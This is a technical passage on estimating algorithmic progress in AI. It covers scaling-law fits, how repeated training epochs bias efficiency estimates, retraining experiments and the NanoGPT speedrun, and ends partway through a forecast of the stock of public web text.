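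AlexNet's last epochs added very little accuracy. It had reached 78.8 percent after 62 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the total saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The learning-rate schedule also affects the measured saving. With the usual schedule, many newer networks reached the target at exactly 31 epochs, right after the first tenfold cut in the learning rate. Hernandez and Brown therefore lowered the rate smoothly for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured saving by a factor of 2 to 4.

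A harder target takes many more epochs. EfficientNet-b1, a larger version of the same design, took 71 epochs to match the 92.9 percent top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50, an older network. The compute needed to reach that accuracy halved every 17 months, almost the same rate as for AlexNet's accuracy. But if ResNet-50 needed about 90 epochs, nearly all of this reduction came from using less compute per epoch, so similar rates can have quite different sources.

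### Separate terms for compute and data

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the trend from about a hundred published ImageNet models, without retraining them. They used an augmented scaling law, which is a scaling law in which compute and data each become more effective every year. For accurate models, it is approximately

1 − P ≈ A/C_eff^α + B/U_eff^β,

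where P is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with its first guess. The two inputs are

C_eff = C × e^(g_C × (Y − 2012)) and U_eff = U × e^(g_U × (Y − 2012)).

C is the training compute, U is the number of images in the training set and Y is the year. The growth rates g_C and g_U measure how fast methods improved. If g_C is positive, a newer model gets the same result from less compute. This is called compute-augmenting progress, and the progress measured by g_U is called data-augmenting.

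The estimated growth rates were about 1.01 a year for compute and 0.38 for data. The interval for data runs from −0.47 to 1.34, so it includes no progress. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for compute implies that the required compute halves every nine months, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 months.

This law's data term includes only the number of distinct images, while its compute term includes every epoch, because Erdil and Besiroglu calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of epochs. The compute term doesn't distinguish more epochs from a larger model, so the law predicts the same effect from ten times as many epochs as from ten times as many operations per image, even if the network has already trained on each image a hundred times.

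Erdil and Besiroglu's main finding, according to the AI trends research organization Epoch AI, is that more than 75 percent of algorithmic progress is compute-augmenting. To estimate such shares, they started from an older model and replaced its compute, data and methods one at a time with those of a newer model. Each factor's share depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged over all possible orders. Compute-augmenting progress explained 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as data-augmenting progress.

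This result depends on counting epochs as compute. A network that needs 4 epochs instead of 90 uses less compute but the same 1.28 million images, so its improvement is compute-augmenting under this law. Hernandez and Brown classify the same improvement as data efficiency. The 75 percent figure therefore includes both better learning from each pass over the data and less compute per image.

The estimated effect of data is also weak because dataset size varied little in the early years. AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, three of the main reference models, all used the same amount of data. Erdil and Besiroglu had to assume in advance that the coefficients were probably close to zero. Without that assumption, about 5 percent of their resampled fits gave unrealistic values for the effect of data.

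The estimated halving time also depends on the accuracy target. In separate estimates for different targets, Erdil and Besiroglu found a halving time of 7.7 months for a first-guess accuracy of 60 percent and 0.7 months for 88 percent. Their law suggests one reason. In its full form, accuracy is the product of a compute factor and a data factor, neither of which can exceed 1. For AlexNet's dataset with 2012 methods, the fitted data factor is about 0.86, so under this law no amount of compute would get a network to 88 percent. A method that does reach 88 percent with that dataset therefore has no finite compute-equivalent gain.

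### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They collected more than 200 published results on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older benchmark. Their starting point was the Chinchilla law, with yearly improvements in parameters and data:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀)).

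Y₀ is a reference year, and the predicted loss is A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β. Ho and colleagues left out the floor, E, because they could not estimate it well from their data. D_eff, which they call effective data, adjusts for the year of publication and is unrelated to Muennighoff's discount for repetition.

They then take compute as proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up. The time in which effective compute doubles is

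T = ln 2/(g_N + g_D).

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves about every 8 months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. Over 2014 to 2023 this would add up to a factor of about 22,000, though they didn't observe a gain of that size in their data.

The estimate has changed somewhat between versions. The preferred fit in the first version gave 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3. For the conference version, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data, and the preferred fit fell to 6.1 months. They also combined a wider range of formulas, which gave a median of 7.5 months. The published abstract gives about 8 months, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5x to 64x a year.

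Nearly all of the estimated progress is in the data term. With the coefficients from the first version, g_N is about 0.06 a year and g_D about 0.9, so the effectiveness of parameters doubles in about 12 years and that of data in about 9 months. This is the reverse of the result for images, where the data term contributed little. But the split for text is unreliable, because neither growth rate alone differs significantly from zero. In resampled fits, one rate is high when the other is low, and only their combined effect is reasonably stable.

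### How the language trend counts epochs

The data term accounts for most of the progress, so the definition of D matters. In the main fit, D is the size of the training dataset, regardless of the number of epochs. A model trained on 100 million tokens for one epoch has the same D as a model trained on them for 40 epochs.

The formula 6ND, which counts six operations per parameter per token, gives the compute of a full training run only if D includes repeated tokens. If D is the dataset size, 6ND gives the compute for one epoch. The main fit uses dataset size, so it measures how fast the required combination of parameters and unique tokens fell. This equals the fall in training compute only if the typical number of epochs stayed the same.

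Ho and colleagues tested two other definitions in an appendix to the first version. One counts all tokens seen, and the other also discounts late epochs, based on Muennighoff's results. About 90 models had no recorded number of epochs, so the team tried both leaving these models out and assuming they were trained for a single epoch.

| Definition of D | Models with unknown epochs | Median doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
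|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size (main fit) | included | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 |
| Tokens seen | left out | 3.5 | 1.4–20.9 |
| Tokens seen | counted as one epoch | 9.1 | 4.8–16.9 |
| Tokens seen, late epochs discounted | left out | 5.7 | 1.7–28.0 |
| Tokens seen, late epochs discounted | counted as one epoch | 9.2 | 4.8–18.1 |

Ho and colleagues conclude that the trend is robust to the definition of D. The intervals overlap, but two are so wide that they would overlap with almost any result. The two fits that assume a single epoch are close to the main fit partly because that assumption makes D equal to the dataset size for about 90 models. The other two fits change the sample as well as the definition. Fitting the model with dataset size on the same smaller sample would have separated these effects, but the appendix doesn't include such a fit.

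Each of these checks redefines D, but none uses a version of the law that includes unique data (U) and the number of epochs as separate variables. The discounted version comes closest, but it assumes a fixed value for repeated tokens instead of estimating it. That value probably varied across the sample, since training settings changed a great deal between 2012 and 2023.

### How repetition can look like progress

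Suppose that training methods do not improve for five years. At the start, a typical model trains on 100 million tokens for 16 epochs. Five years later, a model of the same size trains on 1.6 billion tokens once. Both process 1.6 billion tokens in total, so they use the same compute. With R* = 2.9, the value that suits comparisons at a fixed model size, the early model's repeated data is equivalent to only about 390 million fresh tokens, so the later model has a lower loss.

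If D counts all tokens seen, both models have the same N and D. Only the year differs, so the fit attributes the whole difference between them to yearly improvement. Data appears to have become 4.1 times as effective, or 1.33 times as effective each year, although the later developers only had more text. The actual estimate of 2.8 times a year would compound to about 180 times over five years. On a logarithmic scale, the false progress in this example is a bit more than a quarter of that.

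Using dataset size as D reverses the bias. D rises by a factor of 16, while the value of the text rises by a factor of only 4.1. The fit leaves out the benefit the early model got from 15 extra epochs, so the later model does worse than expected for its larger dataset, and methods appear to have become 3.9 times less effective.

The reverse can happen if developers begin to repeat their data more. Suppose that the early model goes through 100 million tokens once, and the later one goes through the same tokens 16 times:

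| Change over five years, with the same methods | Apparent progress if D is tokens seen | Apparent progress if D is dataset size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens for 16 epochs → 1.6 billion tokens for one epoch | 4.1 times better | 3.9 times worse |
| 100 million tokens for one epoch → 100 million tokens for 16 epochs | 4.1 times worse | 3.9 times better |

The lower right cell is the most misleading. The later run used 16 times as much compute, but a fit based on dataset size would show a nearly fourfold compute saving.

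These errors depend on how much a repeated token is worth. With R* = 15.4, 16 epochs are worth 10.6 times the unique data, so the errors from counting tokens seen shrink from 4.1 to 1.5, and those from using dataset size grow from 3.9 to 10.6. Counting tokens seen is clearly better for runs of only a few epochs, because the first repeats are worth almost as much as fresh text.

The actual history probably looks more like the first row. Ho and colleagues note that early models often trained only on the small training set that comes with the benchmark, while later ones usually trained on a larger corpus first. If the early models went through their small datasets many times, the main fit understates progress, and counting tokens seen overstates it. The fits without the 90 uncertain models have the expected order, with the shortest doubling time for tokens seen and a longer one after discounting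 late epochs, but their intervals are too wide for this to be more than weak evidence. The move away from repeating data may have reversed in recent years. Ho and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, trained for two epochs on text and four on code.

Changing the corpus also has an effect that is hard to separate from that of repetition. A benchmark's training set resembles its test set more closely than general web text does, so early models trained on little text often had the most relevant text. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, without enlarging the training set, lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by about 10 percent, so the change of sources was equivalent to nearly four years of progress. Their law can't show whether a gain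 came from better text or from better use of the same text.

### Efficiency that varies between laboratories

The augmented law assumes that everyone has equally good methods in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that this assumption is implausible and that it biases the result if a laboratory's efficiency is related to the scale of its models.

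The argument is easiest to follow with the data term alone:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − b × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε.

Here b is the yearly fall in ln L from better methods, and ε is the difference between a laboratory's efficiency and the average for its year. The rate of progress is b/β. Because the fit omits ε, the effect of ε gets mixed up with the effects of dataset size and time.

If good data engineering and good algorithms go together, laboratories with larger datasets will also tend to have better methods. The fit then attributes some of the benefit of those methods to data, so it overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. Both biases reverse if companies with better algorithms can release leading models without huge datasets.

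Whitfill simulated the effect with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho's collection. With a true rate of 45 percent a year, the estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between ln D and ε was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much laboratories differ.

Repetition could be one cause of such a correlation. Two laboratories might use the same methods in the same year, but one trains on 100 million tokens 16 times and the other on 1.6 billion tokens once. Their dataset sizes would differ by a factor of 16, but the value of their text would differ by a factor of only 4.1. A fit to such pairs would give about half the true value of β, because ln 4.1/ln 16 is 0.51. The estimated rate of progress would then be twice the true rate, even if dataset sizes had no trend over time.

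This bias is opposite to the one in the first row of the earlier example. A fit based on dataset size overstates progress when small-corpus laboratories repeat data more than others in the same year, and understates it when early laboratories repeat data more than later ones. Both probably happened, so the direction of the overall bias in Ho's main fit is unknown.

Experiments with fixed methods put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Whitfill cites this gap as evidence that the real bias is large. Dividing by an exponent that is nine times too small would overstate progress by a factor of nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

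The missing floor matters because the experimental exponent of 0.37 applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. Ho's fit has no floor, so its model-size and data terms must cover the whole loss, and they fall more slowly. In the corrected Chinchilla law, the total loss of a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens falls only as about D^(−0.05), which is close to Ho's exponent. Leaving out the floor also lowers the estimate of b, and the two errors largely cancel in the ratio b/β. Ho's team tried a version with a floor and got similar exponents, but the estimated floor for the larger WikiText benchmark was almost exactly zero, so the law had hardly changed. The factor of nine is therefore probably too high, although the objection is still valid.

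Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers choose the compute and methods themselves, an approach later reconstructions of the language trend have used. Another option is to find something that changed laboratories' compute but not their algorithms.

### Newer estimates and their ranges

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated progress from benchmark scores instead of loss. They combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, and then estimated the yearly gain in three steps:

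1. They assumed that capability = k × ln C + q, where C is training compute and q is the quality of the methods and data.
2. They estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models of the same generation differ in compute but share their algorithms and data. The average was 0.168.
3. They measured how fast q rose among the most capable models, which was 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

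The second step addresses part of Whitfill's objection, because larger models in the same generation don't also have better methods. But it relies on only twelve models, and the result is very sensitive to k. The estimated gain is 5x a year for the first Llama generation, 4x for Llama 2 and 20x for Llama 3.1. Overall, the estimates range from 1x to 50x. When the team followed the models with the highest q instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

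Anson Ho, lead author on both papers, reviewed the evidence in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, which also covers two other estimates from 2025, one by Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Ho's own best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent range from 2x to 50x.

| Estimate | Training stages covered | Central estimate per year | Range |
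|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 3x | 2x–40x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Scher, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 20x | 2x–200x |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | all training | 10x | 2x–50x |

The estimates agree that progress is fast, but they are not fully independent, since all of them compare published models and share many of the same weaknesses. Ho accepts that Whitfill's objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to the 2024 paper. Ho also finds the rates suspiciously high. If efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, although the two architectures are not very different.

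Better data may explain most of that gap, according to Ho's review. Developers now filter their text heavily and add synthetic text written by other models. Some of the resulting compute savings come from incomplete accounting. DistilBERT, distilled from the larger model BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute, but the 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT. For this reason, Ho and Denain's team excluded models they knew to be distilled.

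The newer method has no term for unique data or epochs, but it counts the compute of every epoch, so extra training on the same text can't be mistaken for a compute saving, as it can when D is the dataset size. Switching from repeated to fresh text at equal compute would still look like progress. For moderate repetition, this error is small compared with the other uncertainties. In Muennighoff's largest comparison, four epochs wasted roughly 15 percent of the compute, equivalent to less than a month of progress at 10x a year. The worst case of partial repetition that Chudnovsky's team measured wasted a third of the compute, or about two months of progress.

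## Experiments that retrain old methods on old and new data

Surveys of published models can't cleanly separate the effects of better methods from those of better training data, because laboratories changed both at once. Researchers can separate them by rebuilding an old method and choosing the data it is trained on. Since late 2025, they have tried training every method on the same corpus, running a contest with a fixed corpus and model size, and training both old and new methods on both old and new corpora.

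### Old and new methods on one corpus

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving in compute that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained every model on C4, the web corpus that Muennighoff's team also used, so better text can't explain any of the gains they measured. Less repetition can't explain them either, because the models needed only a small part of C4. Each trained on 20 or 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest Transformer, with 29 million parameters, used at most about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the corpus.

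The team first took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older one, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats. Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, the AdamW optimizer by 1.67, and normalizing each layer's input instead of its output by 1.87.

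These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the Transformer itself, predicts a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before the Transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. One possible reason is that an old component works worse inside a new model than it did in its original setting, which makes its replacement look more valuable than it was.

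The larger gains appeared when the team trained both kinds of network at several sizes and fitted their losses:

L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM

L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the Transformer

The Transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows as compute increases. Setting the two losses equal shows that the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows roughly as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so the ratio nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. The measured ratio was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 nats and 29 at 4.4 nats.

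The other change whose benefit grows with compute is the division of compute between model size and training text. Under Kaplan's formulas, most additional compute goes to larger models, while the Chinchilla results divide it about equally between the two. Gundlach's team used the Chinchilla law to calculate how much less efficient training is under Kaplan's formulas, without training any models to test this. They assumed that developers had followed those formulas, which is unknown for many models. They therefore count training on more text per parameter as an algorithmic improvement in their total, although the text itself is no better.

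For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the reconstruction gives these savings:

| Change | Saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352x | extrapolated from training runs |
| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | calculated from the Chinchilla law |
| All other changes | 2.6x | component tests and published estimates |
| Total | about 3,360x | |

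The first two changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Spread over 11 years, 3,360x is about 2.1x a year, while Ho's team estimated 2.8x.

The remaining gap to 22,000x is a factor of 6.5, and one possible explanation is better data. Gundlach's team ran no experiments on datasets. They cite a comparison in which most historical web corpora were within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency, and a separate estimate that better tokenizers improve efficiency by 1.68x, but they consider both figures too uncertain to include. Including both would raise the total to about 17,000x.

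That near agreement with the earlier estimate is weak evidence for either estimate, because the extrapolation is so long. The largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs (by the rule C ≈ 6ND), and the 2023 budget is more than 60,000 times larger. With the loss at 10^16 FLOPs unchanged, the total would be 485x if the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, and 35,860x if it were 25 percent larger.

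The LSTM in these experiments also had a modern supply of text. Developers of early language models often repeated small benchmark corpora and relied on dropout. Gundlach's team tried a published dropout recipe on a small LSTM and got a loss of 6.5 nats, compared with 5.9 without dropout, so they didn't use it. Their baseline is therefore an old architecture trained the way developers train models now, and the total of 3,360x excludes any gains the field made when it stopped repeating small corpora.

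### Progress relative to what?

When a saving grows with compute, the rate of progress depends on the model chosen as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. They estimate a 2x saving over an ordinary ("dense") Transformer at any compute budget.

Suppose developers adopt this design once and then change only the amount of compute, which grows about fourfold a year. The saving stays at 2x compared with dense Transformers trained on the same budgets, so the rate of progress is zero. But the same models' saving compared with LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, even though nobody invents anything after the first year.

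A reference method that must repeat a fixed corpus would have the same effect, because extra epochs help less as the budget grows.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues from the dependence on scale that the published estimate of an 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, a trend fitted to published models would show a tenfold gain over seven years, or nearly 40 percent a year, from an invention already complete in 2018. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes estimates that better architectures, optimizers and similar changes have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018.

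Byrnes also doubts a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that progress runs at about 4x a year. Byrnes reasons that Amodei must have in mind a total gain of at least 3,000x over seven years of work on Transformers, which is hard to find in any list of known improvements. Some of that total may be double counting. When a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use might drop from 60 to 40 percent until its engineers restore it. Counting the new chips as growth in compute and the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain counts the same improvement twice. Some readers objected that Amodei may have meant only the current rate, and Byrnes admits to having no experience training language models.

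The objection to the 8-month figure is mainly about how to interpret it. A developer with a 2023 compute budget did need far less compute than they would have needed with an LSTM. But the same inventions saved much less compute at small budgets, only about 20x in total at 10^16 FLOPs in the reconstruction.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a better-documented record of progress at small scale. Entrants train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 nats on FineWeb text. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest run wins. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the baseline of early 2024 took the equivalent of 45 minutes. The record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes and 20 seconds later that year.

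Hans Gundlach, the lead author of the reconstruction, analyzed these records separately in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) and found that almost all of the time saved came from using fewer FLOPs. Faster software contributed a factor of only about 1.1, though the baseline was already highly optimized. Gundlach converts the total saving of roughly 30x into a rate of about 1.6x a year at fixed data and model size.

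That rate depends on the choice of dates. The contest began in 2024, but Gundlach spreads the saving over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, treating the baseline as a stand-in for GPT-2's original methods. Over the contest's roughly two years, a 30-fold saving would be more than 5x a year. The longer period makes more sense if entrants were mostly adopting improvements that others had found since 2019 than if they were finding new ones. The contest's founder has also pointed out that some of the records rely on tricks that work only at this size.

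The speedrun rate of 1.6x a year nearly matches the reconstruction's rate for models trained with about 10^18 FLOPs. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close, and it does not hold for 2019 to 2023, the four years that both cover. Over that period, the reconstruction gives a total saving of 2.85x, while the speedrun rate gives 6.77x.

Because the contest fixes the text, it can't measure progress in data. Gundlach therefore added a rough factor of 10, taken from attempts to reproduce GPT-2, for better data and better use of it. This raises the total from about 30x to 300x and the rate to 2.2x a year.

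### How much of GPT-2's inefficiency was repetition

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on WebText, about 40 gigabytes (roughly 10 billion tokens) of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the open-source code behind the speedrun's baseline, estimates that the model trained on 100 billion tokens in total, or about 10 epochs.

Karpathy later matched the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending for a short passage. He trained the new model on fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value. Matching the smallest GPT-2 took fewer than 10 billion tokens. These figures imply a data saving of 3 to 4x for the large model and about 10x for the small one.

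The newer text is better filtered, and the new models generally train on it only once, so the comparison combines two effects. The effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues can roughly separate their contributions to the saving for the large model. With R* = 15.4, 10 epochs on 10 billion tokens count as 78 billion fresh tokens. Avoiding repetition then explains a factor of 1.3, and better text, together with any other differences in training, explains 2.6. With R* = 2.9, the same 10 epochs count as only 38 billion fresh tokens, so avoiding repetition explains a factor of 2.7 and everything else explains 1.3.

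*One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019), published the same year as GPT-2, suggests a similar range. It compared training for 10 epochs on 45 million tokens with training for one epoch on 450 million. In one comparison, the run on fresh text took 20,000 steps to match the best loss of the repeated run, which took 65,000. The speedup was 3.3x for models with 45 and 128 million parameters and 1.9x for one with 18 million, which had the most text per parameter. The largest GPT-2 had more text per parameter than any of these models, so repetition probably slowed its training by a factor toward the lower end of the range.

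Komatsuzaki also pointed out that OpenAI could easily have collected more pages for WebText. Developers who built their own corpora were repeating text out of habit, and one pass over a larger corpus would have given a better model for the same compute. Gundlach takes the same view of GPT-2, summing it up as "it is not the data, but how you use it", and guesses that better text alone would account for a 2 to 4x saving at a fixed corpus size.

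Overtraining is another source of the tenfold saving for the smallest GPT-2. At 100 billion tokens, that model had seen about 800 tokens per parameter, 40 times the compute-optimal ratio, so the later part of its training would have added little even with fresh text. Gundlach used this factor of 10 to get from 30x to 300x. Using the large model's factor of about 3.3 instead would give a total of 100x and a yearly rate of about 1.9x.

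### The uncertain number of epochs

OpenAI never published how many epochs it trained GPT-2 for, and estimates range from about 12 to 100. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-sourced figure, about 12, citing personal communication with GPT-2's developers. Komatsuzaki lists the number as not reported, but suggests 20 or 100. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) inferred about 42 from another person's report, but calls the numbers shaky. Epoch AI considers 12 the most credible value, but uses 20, roughly the average of the possibilities, to estimate GPT-2's compute in its database.

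The last two columns of the table apply the effective-data formula to each estimate:

| Estimate | Epochs | Average value of a token, R* = 15.4 | Average value of a token, R* = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's total, used by Gundlach | about 10 | 78% of a fresh token | 38% |
| Carlini and colleagues | about 12 | 74% | 32% |
| Komatsuzaki, lower figure | 20 | 60% | 19% |
| Thomas | about 42 | 36% | 9% |
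| Komatsuzaki, higher figure | 100 | 16% | 4% |

A higher epoch count for GPT-2 makes the apparent saving from data larger, because GPT-2's compute rises in proportion. At 20 epochs, the saving for the large model would be nearly 7x instead of 3.3x. But under R* = 2.9, effective data has almost reached its ceiling of about 39 billion tokens by the tenth epoch. Further epochs then add compute but almost no effective data, so the part of the saving that could come from better text stays at about 1.3x whatever the true epoch count.

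Gundlach finds that training costs give some support to the low figure. The large GPT-2 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Hardware became about 10 times cheaper per operation over that period, and the new run used about a third of the compute. The remaining factor of 2 to 2.5 would come from running the chips more efficiently. If GPT-2 had trained for 20 epochs, almost none of the drop in cost would be left for chip efficiency to explain, which is implausible given how much the software improved. Gundlach warns, though, that the prices and epoch counts could easily be off by a factor of 4.

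A newer comparison has the same weakness. Willison (2026) records that in January 2026 Karpathy's nanochat project beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, a 600-fold fall in cost. Byrnes suggests that this might be 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from better-optimized software and 8x from better data. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, to check that a modest rate of algorithmic progress could fit the total. He attributes the 8x for data to the careful selection of FineWeb-Edu and makes no separate allowance for GPT-2's repeated passes over its training data.

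### Crossing model recipes with corpora

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Forecasters typically use "algorithmic" for all progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Qwen3 was trained on more text and, more importantly, on text much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

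Millidge presents this as a judgment from experience, without detailed evidence. The Qwen3 example doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, since a larger corpus also allows more training. To isolate it, Millidge proposed training models with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, using the same amount of compute.

A team ran a larger version of this test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText (an open copy of GPT-2's WebText) to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of recipe and corpus on 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs with the same tokenizer, and searched for the best model size at each compute budget. Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple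 choice.

At 10^19 FLOPs, newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. So training on UltraFineWeb took only about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs to match the score reached with OpenWebText at 10^19. The annual reductions are 1.51x for data and 1.24x for recipes.

#### Whether the old corpus ran out

OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, so the result could have included a penalty for repeating it. The budget shows that it probably didn't. At 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, and the rule for training compute becomes

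C ≈ 6ND = 0.3 × D².

Training a compute-optimal model for one pass over 9 billion tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs. At 10^19 FLOPs, the compute-optimal model has about 290 million parameters and is trained on 5.8 billion tokens, less than two thirds of the corpus. Only models with fewer than about 185 million parameters would have needed a second epoch at that budget. These smaller models could have affected the result only if the best ratio for this corpus was roughly 50 or more tokens per parameter.

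The factor of 12 therefore mostly measures the quality of the text, unlike the factor of 10 from the GPT-2 comparison. With more compute, the same experiment would mix the effects of text quality and corpus size. At 20 tokens per parameter, training would take about two epochs of OpenWebText at 10^20 FLOPs, six at 10^21 and 20 at 10^22. Muennighoff's results suggest that repetition would do little harm for the first four epochs, or up to about 4 × 10^20 FLOPs. Beyond that, a growing part of the measured data gain would come from UltraFineWeb's larger size. To measure quality separately, the researchers would have to cut UltraFineWeb to OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens and repeat both equally.

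#### What the factor of 12 measures

Multiplying the two savings overstates their combined effect. Their product is 44x, but when the team compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, it found a joint gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. The team describes the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But that result is for scores at one compute budget. It would apply to compute savings only if scores rose equally fast with compute for every combination of data and recipe.

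The result also depends heavily on the tests. The Pile, a 2020 corpus, did worse than OpenWebText, although its makers had broadened it with scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and a programming test might well have reversed the order. Gundlach has the same doubt about HellaSwag, since FineWeb-Edu may simply resemble that test more than WebText does. This fits Millidge's view that "high quality" data is largely data that resembles the tasks developers measure.

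Byrnes agrees that better data raises benchmark scores but doubts that it lowers perplexity much, and perplexity is the measure behind the 8-month estimate. His doubt seems too strong for WikiText, where better data sources alone cut perplexity by about a third in the experiment that Ho's team cited.

The recipes probably matter more than 3.7x suggests. The team tuned little besides the learning rate, and many changes since 2019 were meant to stabilize very large runs or make long texts practical to process, neither of which saves compute in a small model. The team also expects data quality to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Heavy filtering would leave those models so little text that training would have to repeat it for dozens of epochs. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares heavily filtered corpora, repeated as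 needed, with larger ones of lower quality, and argues that filtering is still worthwhile.

The grid shows a large gain from data, but it tests only part of Millidge's argument. Millidge attributes much of the recent progress to synthetic text and to examples that companies pay experts to write, whereas most of the grid's corpora are different selections from the same web crawls. Synthetic text is also hard to classify as an improvement in data or in algorithms, because better algorithms can produce a model that writes better training text for the next one.

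## Forecasts of scaling from a finite stock of text

Heavy filtering improves a corpus by discarding most of it, but developers have still enlarged their datasets because the web contained far more text than they used. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known forecast of when this growth will end. A 2024 revision moved the date when good text runs out from 2024 to 2028, partly because it counts the benefit of training on the same text more than once.

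### The stock of public text

The revised estimate has three steps:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about four bytes. With the uncertainty in each figure, the central estimate is 510 trillion tokens, and the 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
2. Developers can train on 10 to 40 percent of that text without a significant loss of performance. The middle of this range on a logarithmic scale is 20 percent, which leaves about 100 trillion unique tokens.
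3. Training for several epochs multiplies the value of the text by 3 to 5. Muennighoff's results suggested a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times, but Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure because a 15-fold gain would take an inefficient number of epochs. A factor of 4 gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

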